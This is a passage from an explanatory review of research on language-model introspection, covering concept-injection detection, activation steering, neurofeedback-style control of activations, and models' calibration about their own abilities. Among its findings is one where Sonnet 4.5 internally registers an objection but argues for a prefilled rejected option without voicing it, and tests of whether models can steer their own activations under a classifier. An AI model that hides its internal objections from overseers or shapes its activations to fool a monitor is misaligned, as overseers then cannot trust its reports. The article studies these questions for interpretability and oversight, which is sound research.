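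| Thoughts and text | Naming the concept and copying the sentence | All were well above chance; Opus 4 and 4.1 did best |
| Prefilled answers | How much a matching injection reduced claims of an accident | Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect; many others showed some |
| Thinking of a word | Trace of the word with "think" compared with "don't think" | All showed a difference; it was typically larger in older, less capable models |

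Opus 4 and 4.1 lead every test of self-report, so their lead doesn't depend on one prompt. But they are successive versions in one product line, which makes their shared lead closer to one observation than two. If introspection improved with capability, the other seven models should also rank roughly in order of capability, and on the main test they don't. The second test in the table fits that idea better, since Sonnet 4 belongs to the same generation as Opus 4. But that test is easier to pass without any awareness, because a model can name the concept just because the vector makes it more likely to do so.

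The ranking also depends on post-training. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which were trained not to refuse requests and whose post-training put less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness. Several of them often claimed to notice thoughts when there were none. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 did this too, most often naming "apple" or "elephant", while the released Opus 4 never did. Post-training therefore seems to contribute a lot to the released models' perfect record on control trials.

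The helpful-only versions of Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5, however, noticed real injections significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Some older released models also tended not to take part, so some of the Opus 4 models' lead may reflect how Anthropic trained its assistants to talk about themselves.

Models that had only been through pretraining did badly. They had fairly high rates of false positives, and none had a net score above zero, where the net score is

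$$\text{net score} = P(\text{notices and names} \mid \text{injection}) - P(\text{claims to notice} \mid \text{no injection})$$

This measure penalises guessing. A model that always replied "Yes, it's about elephants" would score close to -100%, because every claim on a control trial counts against it, but a claim on an injection trial counts in its favour only if it names the right concept. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that pretrained models detect nothing, since an injection might make them claim to notice something more often without helping them name it. It does show that they can't do the full task, and Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to strong performance. He can't say whether the differences among the finished models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

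Each model's score also comes from the layer and strength that worked best for it. This is a sensible way to compare models of different designs, but it makes small differences between them harder to trust, because each score is a best case, like the 20% for Opus 4.1.

The fourth experiment shows no comparable improvement, at least if better control means a larger difference between "think" and "don't think". But Lindsey notes that in the Claude 3 models, the representation of the word was still present in the final layer, where it could influence the next token. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by then, so the model could represent "aquariums" without being more likely to write it. That could be finer control, or newer models may just be more confident about the next word, which would outweigh everything else in the last layers.

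### Which activations a model can put into words

Lindsey finished his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers ran a variant of the injection test on that model to learn which activations a model can put into words. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), makes a comparison with the human brain, which adjusts your posture without your noticing but lets you describe an image that pops into your head.

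The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. For layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ denotes the activations at that layer on token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ denotes the activations in the last layer on the same token or a later one. The average is over 1,000 prompts, so it reflects what a pattern generally disposes the model to say rather than its effect in one context. Combining this average with the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for each token, gives every token its own direction in the activations. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. They account for less than 10% of the variation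 in the activations, a part the researchers call the J-space.

In their version of the injection test, the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply themselves, so that Sonnet 4.5 had already claimed to detect a thought and only had to name it. With no injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", which was also a common false report from the helpful-only Opus 4. The lens showed that "elephant" was active while the model was reading the question. They then injected the direction for a single token, such as "lightning", during the user's message. In most trials the model named the injected word, and in the "lightning" example it did not mention lightning earlier in its reply.

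Next they made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each one into the part in the J-space and the rest. The J-space part carried only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but at its best strength it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure token directions did. The rest rarely led the model to name the concept, even at strengths several times larger.

A related test on Sonnet 4.5 produced the same pattern. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of the item's vector for that of another item moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector.

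These results help explain how a model names a planted concept, but not how it notices one. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept 54% of the time. This does not show an improvement on Opus 4.1's 20%, because the researchers had already written "yes" for the model. The rate fell to 9% when they switched off the 1% of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that do most to pass J-space content along. It did not fall when they switched off randomly chosen heads instead.

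The split may also complicate the comparison across the nine models. If only a small part of a concept vector can affect a model's reports, the same recipe at the same strength may give some models more of that part than others. Some of the differences between models in Lindsey's tests could then come from the vectors rather than from introspection.

### States a model uses or registers but does not report

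A model can also use information that it can't report. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activations with the "French" one. The model said the passage was in French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently had another representation of the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions.

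In a second example, the model had to keep the lines of a passage to a consistent length, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model correctly answered "46". So asking a question can put information into a form that the model can report. Self-reports may therefore be more informative than the model's ordinary output, but they describe the model's state while answering, which may differ from its state while doing the work.

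The researchers also repeated the test of thinking about something on request, measuring how often the target concept became the lens's top reading. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top reading across several layers. Larger models tended to succeed more often. This trend concerns only how reliably a model represents a concept when told to, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Lindsey's finding that older models had a larger gap between the instructions "think" and "don't think". The measure is also sensitive to wording, since merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

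Instructions not to think about something mostly failed. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, the bridge appeared in its J-space anyway, and so did the word "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared on 82% of such trials and words beginning with "fail" on 93%. Before post-training, the figures were 30% and 17%. None of these words appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the post-trained model was registering its own failure, which would fit Lindsey's finding that post-training matters. They have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, caused these words to appear.

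Post-training may also produce reactions that the model doesn't express in its reply. The researchers found pairs of options on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" then became strongly active in its J-space, much more so than in the pretrained model, yet in 88% of cases Sonnet 4.5 still argued for the rejected option. When the prefilled statement was a factual error, it almost always corrected itself or stopped. On preferences, then, the model usually didn't mention its objection, even though the objection was in a form it could put into words.

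## Whether detecting a planted concept counts as introspection

Lindsey's score combines noticing an injected concept with naming it, though he considered noticing more interesting. In 2026, three research teams studied noticing more closely in open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can inspect and alter. All three found models that notice injections, but they disagree about whether this is introspection or a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

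### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main test on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other nouns, and tried many layers and strengths, running about 61,600 injection trials with Qwen and 26,300 with Llama. At the best layer, with incoherent replies excluded, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%.

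Neither model claimed to notice anything in its control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of them and Llama 50, even fewer than Lindsey's 100.

Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Qwen detected concepts most often at layer 30 but named them correctly most often at layer 70. The grader counted any word with a related meaning as correct.

"Apple" made up 3,542 (75%) of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. When asked to "Name a word" without an injection, Qwen answers "apple" 97% of the time, so the word seems to be its default. Llama almost never answers "apple" to that prompt, and Lederman and Mahowald cannot explain why it guesses "apple" too. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

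Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something unusual has happened but not what, and then guesses. They attribute its occasional correct answers to the injection pushing it towards the right word. They argue that if the model could identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses would be related to the right answer. The lenient grading weakens this argument, because the grader had already counted related words as correct, leaving only unrelated ones among the wrong guesses.

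Their other experiments are better evidence. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept, such as "Bread." At the layers where this helped Qwen most, it raised naming by 17.7 percentage points and noticing by 11.4. There were still no false positives, so the odd word alone did not lead the models to report an injected thought.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. Qwen noticed the injection about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at a middle or late layer. They also measured when guesses appeared in the reply. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after about 15 words with injections at layer 20 and about 43 words with injections at layer 35, as if the injection needed time to overcome Qwen's tendency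 to guess "apple". In many replies, Qwen had already said "yes" in its first word.

### Hands, cows and other models

Lindsey had checked that injections do not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to ordinary questions. Lederman and Mahowald found much the same in their two models, although Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of injected trials. They then presented false claims in the same way as the injection test. For example, the user told the model that half of the trials would give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it could feel them.

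With a concept injected at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said it could feel hands in 29% of trials. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies, and never without an injection. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, in roughly 30% to 60% of trials in this range of settings. So injection seems to specifically affect answers to the question about injected thoughts, but a sizeable part of the detection rate may come from the model becoming more likely to accept strange claims.

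The researchers also showed the model a conversation with another AI model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. The model had no evidence about the other model, yet at many layers it answered yes roughly as often as when asked about itself. At those layers, its reports about itself are not evidence of introspection.

At some early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in the other model. An earlier version of the paper took this as a sign of direct access to internal states. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that interpretation, because the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen, detection at the early layers was also low. A gap often remained when they used a short prompt about another model, but they consider the results too sensitive to wording to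 settle the matter.

### How Gemma 3 arrives at "yes"

Behaviour alone cannot show how a model reaches its answer, so Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues studied the internal workings of Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected 500 concepts, and with injection at layer 37 of 62 the model detected about 39% of them, with no false positives. Lindsey advised the project, so it is not an independent check of his work.

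They first tested whether some concept vectors simply happen to point in a direction $d$ that makes the model say yes. If so, it should matter which way round two concepts are subtracted, because

$$d \cdot (v_A - v_B) = -\,d \cdot (v_B - v_A)$$

At most one of the two differences could push the model towards yes. But the model noticed both differences for 23.3% of pairs of concepts it usually noticed, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts it usually missed.

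A single direction does matter, however. For concepts the model usually noticed, Macar and colleagues replaced the vector's component along the most informative direction with the corresponding component from a concept it usually missed, and detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except that component instead reduced detection to 44.4%.

They then broke the computation in the later layers down into features, patterns that each respond to a particular kind of content. Some features, called gates, are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. These suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes". The gates become less active whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it, as one would expect of an anomaly detector.

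Interventions support this account. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% when the researchers returned the strongest gates to their normal level during an injection. The model claimed to notice something up to 25.1% of the time when they gave the gates their injected values in a run with no injection. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

Returning the gates to normal had a much smaller effect on naming. When the researchers wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates back at their normal level. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that noticing and naming are largely separate. But some of the evidence carriers do respond to content. For "granite", they include a feature for geological terms, so detection uses some information about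 the concept even if the model can't report it.

### What post-training adds

Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B said yes about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one (39.5% to 41.7%). To find when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested published checkpoints from successive stages of the training of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, OLMo still had many false positives. The change came with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

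They then trained the supervised version on 5,000 such pairs in several ways. The detection rate was 14.4 points above the false-positive rate after DPO, 13.5 points below it after training on the preferred answers alone, and 21.8 points below it when the preferences were reversed. The contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter more than the subject, since preference pairs from any one subject area produced some effect, though the researchers do not know why.

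Models may become sensitive to injections before post-training. Rubin and colleagues found that a pretrained OLMo model could often pick out which sentence they had disturbed, a test that doesn't require a yes-or-no answer. Gemma's gates were also much weaker before post-training. Both results would fit if pretraining produces some sensitivity to disturbances and preference training teaches the model to say no unless it has evidence. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different disturbances.

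Post-training also teaches assistants to deny having thoughts, which could hide a real ability. Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations the direction that leads it to refuse requests. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both noticed and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues call this increase modest, but if injections were rare, most detections at that rate would be false. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion weights gave similar results.

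The researchers obtained a larger gain by training one fixed vector and adding it to the model's activations on every trial. The training examples covered 400 concepts and gave the desired answer for each trial. On 100 other concepts, the detection rate rose by about 75 points, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by about 55, with no false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it cannot carry information about whether an injection took place, so the model must already have had that information. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive about reporting it.

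Even changing the prompt can have a large effect. Macar and colleagues cite a study by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a prompt with accurate information about how introspection works raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. In all of these cases, a low score under the standard prompt is a poor measure of how much information the model has.

### An obsession written into the prompt

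Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections. They object that in Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of these the model detected. They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", which leaves the activations unchanged but uses the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every reply.

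When the models could only answer "injected" or "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections. But both also often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of trials with an obsessive prompt, but in only 10.9% of trials with an actual injection. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

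A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably choose "injected" if the only other option is that nothing happened. So the researchers added a second version that also let models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did little better than chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. The table gives Llama's answers for one of the two wordings tested.

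| What the researchers did | Llama answered "nothing" | Llama answered "injection" | Llama answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama usually detected that something had happened when the researchers injected a concept, but it was almost as likely to attribute the change to the prompt as to its activations. It attributed the change to the prompt more often after an injection than after a manipulation of the prompt. However, it answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for obsessive prompts, so it may have had a slight ability to tell them apart. The results also varied a lot from concept to concept.

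The test has two weaknesses as evidence about introspection. First, the obsessive text is visible in the prompt, so a model could do well by looking for it and treating any other oddity as an injection. Llama missed the manipulation more than half the time, which suggests that it was also bad at recognising or reporting what was in its prompt. Second, the researchers used the settings at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant injecting at layer 2 of 80. Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. At layer 2, the activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt, so it is less surprising that the model mixed up injections and prompt text.

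### Labels computed from a model's own activations

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test that Li Ji-An and colleagues published in 2025. In this test, researchers give a model sentences describing actions, some of them immoral, and label each sentence 0 or 1 based on how far the model's activations for it point in a chosen direction. In a new conversation, the model sees labeled examples and has to predict the labels of other sentences. Ji-An and colleagues found that models could do this and concluded that models can monitor their own activations.

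The labels come from the model's activations, but the model may be able to predict them from the text alone. If the chosen direction separates moral from immoral actions, the model can learn that sentences about immoral actions are labelled 1. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the direction, so the direction had no clear meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

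Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions along which the activations vary most, which are found without any moral labels. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's representation of the input words before the first layer. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results in both tests.

The same method undermines a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. They had models predict how strongly the models' own activations represented a fact they knew (the capital of France is Paris) and a false alternative from the prompt (Rome). A classifier given only representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did about as well as the models or better. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier predicted which of three labels applied to the known fact with 50% accuracy, compared with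 46% for the model.

These controls show that the published results do not require privileged access, though a better version of the test might require it. Shuffling the labels also makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to access. A model might be able to monitor meaningful aspects of its activations, such as how immoral a sentence seems, but not an arbitrary direction.

Ji-An and colleagues also claimed that models can control their activations. They asked a model to write a sentence that would earn a particular label, and its activations moved in the right direction. Aoki and colleagues point out that a model can achieve this by writing a kind sentence. In another version, the researchers replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence, but the model's activations could still have reflected a plan to write something kind.

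In September 2026, Aoki and colleagues published a stricter test modelled on neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. The model writes the same neutral sentence 50 times, and after each attempt it receives a score that it must try to increase. A classifier reads the activations and estimates the probability $p$ that the sentence is, for example, positive in tone. The researchers reward either the positive or the negative direction:

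$$s_{\text{positive}} = \lfloor 100p \rfloor, \qquad s_{\text{negative}} = 100 - s_{\text{positive}}$$

They never tell the model what the score measures, and a control group of trials gets random scores. Since the sentence stays the same, a reader of the conversation can't work out what is being rewarded.

For sentiment at the middle layer, the classifier's estimate rose over the 50 turns whichever direction the researchers rewarded, and even when the scores were random. They compared the two reward directions in 120 combinations of model, sentence type, layer and measure, and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45. All the effects were small. Sentiment gave the strongest results, with 24 of 40 comparisons significant.

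Even these results may not show that the model controls its activations. If the classifier rates a sentence as slightly positive, the model gets high scores when the researchers reward positivity and low scores when they reward negativity. High scores may read like praise and make the activations more positive without the model trying to change them. The random scores don't rule this out, because they don't depend on how positive the activations already are.

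### Whether an alarm that cannot name its cause is introspection

The main reply to Singh and colleagues is that an injection leaves the prompt unchanged, so the signal is internal by design. Singh and colleagues agree that the test therefore satisfies privileged access, which makes it stronger than Ji-An's test, where the input reveals the answer.

Morris and Plunkett's concern about causal bypassing, that an intervention might produce a correct report without going through the state being reported, is also weaker here because, as Macar and colleagues note, the "bread" vector has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. They also ruled out the possibility that Gemma was just responding to the size of the vector, as in the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues use as an example of detection without monitoring. Gemma's circuit does fairly well on one of Singh and colleagues'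 signs of real monitoring, responding to many kinds of abnormality. But nobody has shown that the model uses the signal for anything else, such as hedging an answer.

A model that fails to name the source of a disturbance may still be monitoring its states, just as a person can feel uneasy without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add that a model could also pass their three-way test without any monitoring, by learning what injections typically look like. So their experiment does not settle whether models monitor themselves. It does show that "steering awareness" is too strong a name for the ability, since the models' reports do not specifically track interventions on their activations.

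The remaining disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* requires only "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's explanations of itself and its internal mechanisms or behaviour. Detecting an injection could satisfy that definition. Lederman and Mahowald also count content-agnostic detection as introspection, and compare the model's wrong guesses about the concept with the mistaken explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave.

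Under the earlier working definition, a model's report that something is unusual counts as introspection at the settings where models beat the controls for strange claims and for other models. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence of introspection. A model that can only say that something is unusual would be of limited use for oversight. Its report might prompt a developer to investigate, but the model could not be trusted to say what is wrong, and it might give the same report for an odd prompt.

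### An older open model that seems to beat Claude

Singh and colleagues observe that if detection is evidence of introspection, Llama 3.1 70B is substantially better at introspection than the Claude models Lindsey tested. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July 2024, about a year before Anthropic released Opus 4.1. The two sets of scores do not measure the same thing, so the comparison does not refute the idea that introspection improves with each generation.

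| Model | Notices an injection | Notices and names it | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusal removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

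Lindsey's 20% includes only replies that named the concept. On that measure, Opus 4.1 scores higher than both large open models. But even this comparison is rough, because Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald excluded them and used a grader that accepted related words. The two studies also used different concepts, layers and strengths.

The two rows for Gemma are a bigger problem for finding a trend. Removing one direction from its activations raised its detection rate by 53 points, and raising the strength from 2 to 4 without removing anything took it from about 11% to about 39%. Both changes exceed the 22-point detection gap between Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The reluctance that Lindsey saw in some older Claude models could therefore by itself make newer ones look better.

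Larger models don't do better in the neurofeedback results either. Aoki and colleagues found significant effects in 19 of 30 comparisons for Qwen3-8B but only 6 of 30 for Qwen3-32B. Outsiders can't check whether the Claude ranking would hold under a different method, because injecting a concept requires access to the model's activations, which only Anthropic has.

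## Knowing what it knows and whether it will succeed

Anyone can test whether a model knows the limits of its abilities, because the test requires only the model's forecasts and results, not access to its activations. This kind of self-knowledge also has the most obvious practical use, since a model that could tell which questions it would get wrong could decline them or ask for help.

### Calibration and discrimination

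Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of 100 tasks, then attempts them all and solves 60. Its forecasts are calibrated if the estimates match the results, so that it solves 90% of the tasks it gave a 90% chance. They discriminate if it gave higher chances to the tasks it solved than to the ones it failed. If it gave every task a 60% chance, its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't discriminate at all.

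The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast $\hat p$ than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat p_{\text{solved}} > \hat p_{\text{failed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\hat p_{\text{solved}} = \hat p_{\text{failed}})$$

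Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Overconfidence, the average forecast minus the success rate, is a simple measure of calibration. The Brier score reflects both sorting and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a solved task counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, so lower is better.

The table compares an invented model with two possible successors. All three solve 60 of the 100 tasks.

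| | 50 tasks it was surer of | Other 50 tasks | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Says 90%, solves 40 | Says 80%, solves 20 | 25 points | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Successor A | Says 80%, solves 40 | Says 40%, solves 20 | 0 points | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Successor B | Says 90%, solves 48 | Says 80%, solves 12 | 25 points | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Successor A is no better than the original model at telling which tasks it will solve, but the probabilities it gives now match how often it succeeds. Successor B is much better at telling which tasks it will solve, but it is as overconfident as the original. Its Brier score is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering "50%".

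A developer who knows that a model is overconfident can correct its forecasts by lowering them all. This adjustment can't make the model better at telling its successes from its failures, so discrimination is better evidence of self-knowledge than calibration.

### What improved with size in 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights. Most of the tests used models that had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each lettered option. Larger models were better calibrated in almost every case. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

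They then had the models answer open questions, including trivia, arithmetic and programming problems. They showed each model one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). The answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. This gap widened with model size, so the models' ability to judge answers improved more with size than their ability to produce them.

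Models of different sizes are hard to compare on this task because each judges its own answers. Models of every size found it easier to sort right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, so a large model has a harder job. But the smallest models' programs almost never worked, so those models could get a good Brier score by calling nearly every program false.

Judging whether Thomas Jefferson was the third president tests a model's knowledge of the world, even if the model proposed the answer. So Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the models to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

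The same estimates were less reliable on subjects outside the training. The AUROC was 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for predicting the last word of a passage. Larger models generally did better on these subjects too, but their calibration was often poor. For example, the largest model, trained only on trivia, already had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but its Brier score was 0.194. When it was also trained on arithmetic and other subjects, its AUROC rose slightly to 0.987 and its Brier score fell to 0.042.

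The estimates also depended on what was in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, its estimate rose to 78%. The researchers had not trained it on questions with sources attached, so it can't only have been relying on a memorised list of topics it knew.

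Later work gives some support to the effect of size. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models they tested showed some understanding of how much they knew, provided they were large enough.

The 2022 results don't transfer directly to today's assistants. When Kadavath's team briefly tested models after post-training, their probabilities looked badly miscalibrated because post-training had made them too extreme, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Most later studies also ask the model to state a percentage or act on its confidence, instead of reading its token probabilities.

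### Hard for this model or hard for any model

A model can often recognise a hard question without inspecting itself. A question about a minor poet's middle name looks hard to anyone, as does one full of specialised chemistry. Pretraining gives a model plenty of evidence about which facts people seldom mention and which problems people get wrong. A forecast based on this evidence may be accurate and useful, but another model could make the same one, since models largely agree on which subjects are hard.

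To separate the two, we can look at questions that one model can answer and another can't. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design and 12 billion weights each but different pretraining data. Their test questions included 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. B's average was 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right.

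So each model had some information specific to itself, but a difference of about 6 points is small when one model always succeeds and the other always fails. To control for what a model can learn from a training record alone, the researchers also trained each model on the other's record, much as Binder and colleagues did two years later.

| | Predicting what A knows (AUROC) | Predicting what B knows (AUROC) |
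|---|---|---|
| Training started from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Training started from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted itself better than A predicted B, but A had no such advantage in predicting itself. B may have been the better forecaster, which would exaggerate its advantage and hide any that A had. Averaging the two comparisons removes this effect and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting itself. Both models beat chance by around 0.35, so nearly all of their ability came from recognising what both models would find hard.

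### Passing a question to a teammate

When a model states its confidence, it may be imitating how people talk about being sure. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman avoids this problem by inferring confidence from choices, as psychologists do with animals. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions in separate conversations, so he could check whether it handed over the ones it tended to get wrong.

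He tested 17 models and variants from six developers, released between early 2024 and August 2025. The four question sets covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. To control for general difficulty, he used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for other factors. These factors included a question's topic, its length and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

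The partial correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3. It tended to rise with the models' overall capability, and this trend was significant on three of the four sets. Few models had a clear positive result on all four.

Correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, since a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. For some models, Ackerman could instead measure how evenly they had spread their probabilities across the multiple-choice options. Models passed more often on questions where the spread had been more even, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. These correlations also rose with capability.

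Most models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, ever helped its team do better than the more accurate teammate could have done alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, produced no gain. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too readily, GPT-5 most of all, which Ackerman attributes to post-training. When Opus 4.1 was free to explain its choices, its explanations often contradicted one another.

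Surface cues also misled the models. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they did better than average on them. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy.

These controls remove much of the effect of general difficulty, but perhaps not all of it. A question can be hard for language models for reasons unrelated to its length, its topic, or how many graduates know the answer. Controlling for whether other models got each question right would be stricter.

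Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, is closer to self-prediction. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its answer was wrong, and must choose a different answer without seeing its original one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that. For comparison, the model is sometimes told only that its answer was lost in transmission.

Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best did so only about half as much as they should have. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) succeeded on both multiple-choice sets, and random choice, picking implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain their success. OpenAI's models were poor at delegating, however, so a model's ability to judge its confidence may be separate from its ability to anticipate its own answer. Ackerman thinks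 post-training may affect both.

### Forecasting success on programming tasks

In Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the forecasts are explicit.

The researchers showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python problems and asked them to estimate, from 0% to 100%, their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They told the models that a wrong forecast could lead to a very serious mistake. The models attempted the problems in separate conversations. The researchers switched off reasoning because a model that can reason privately might solve a problem before forecasting the result.

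Every model was overconfident, but most distinguished their successes from their failures better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability increased, and the AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend on either measure. The Claude models started with worse scores, though, and most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

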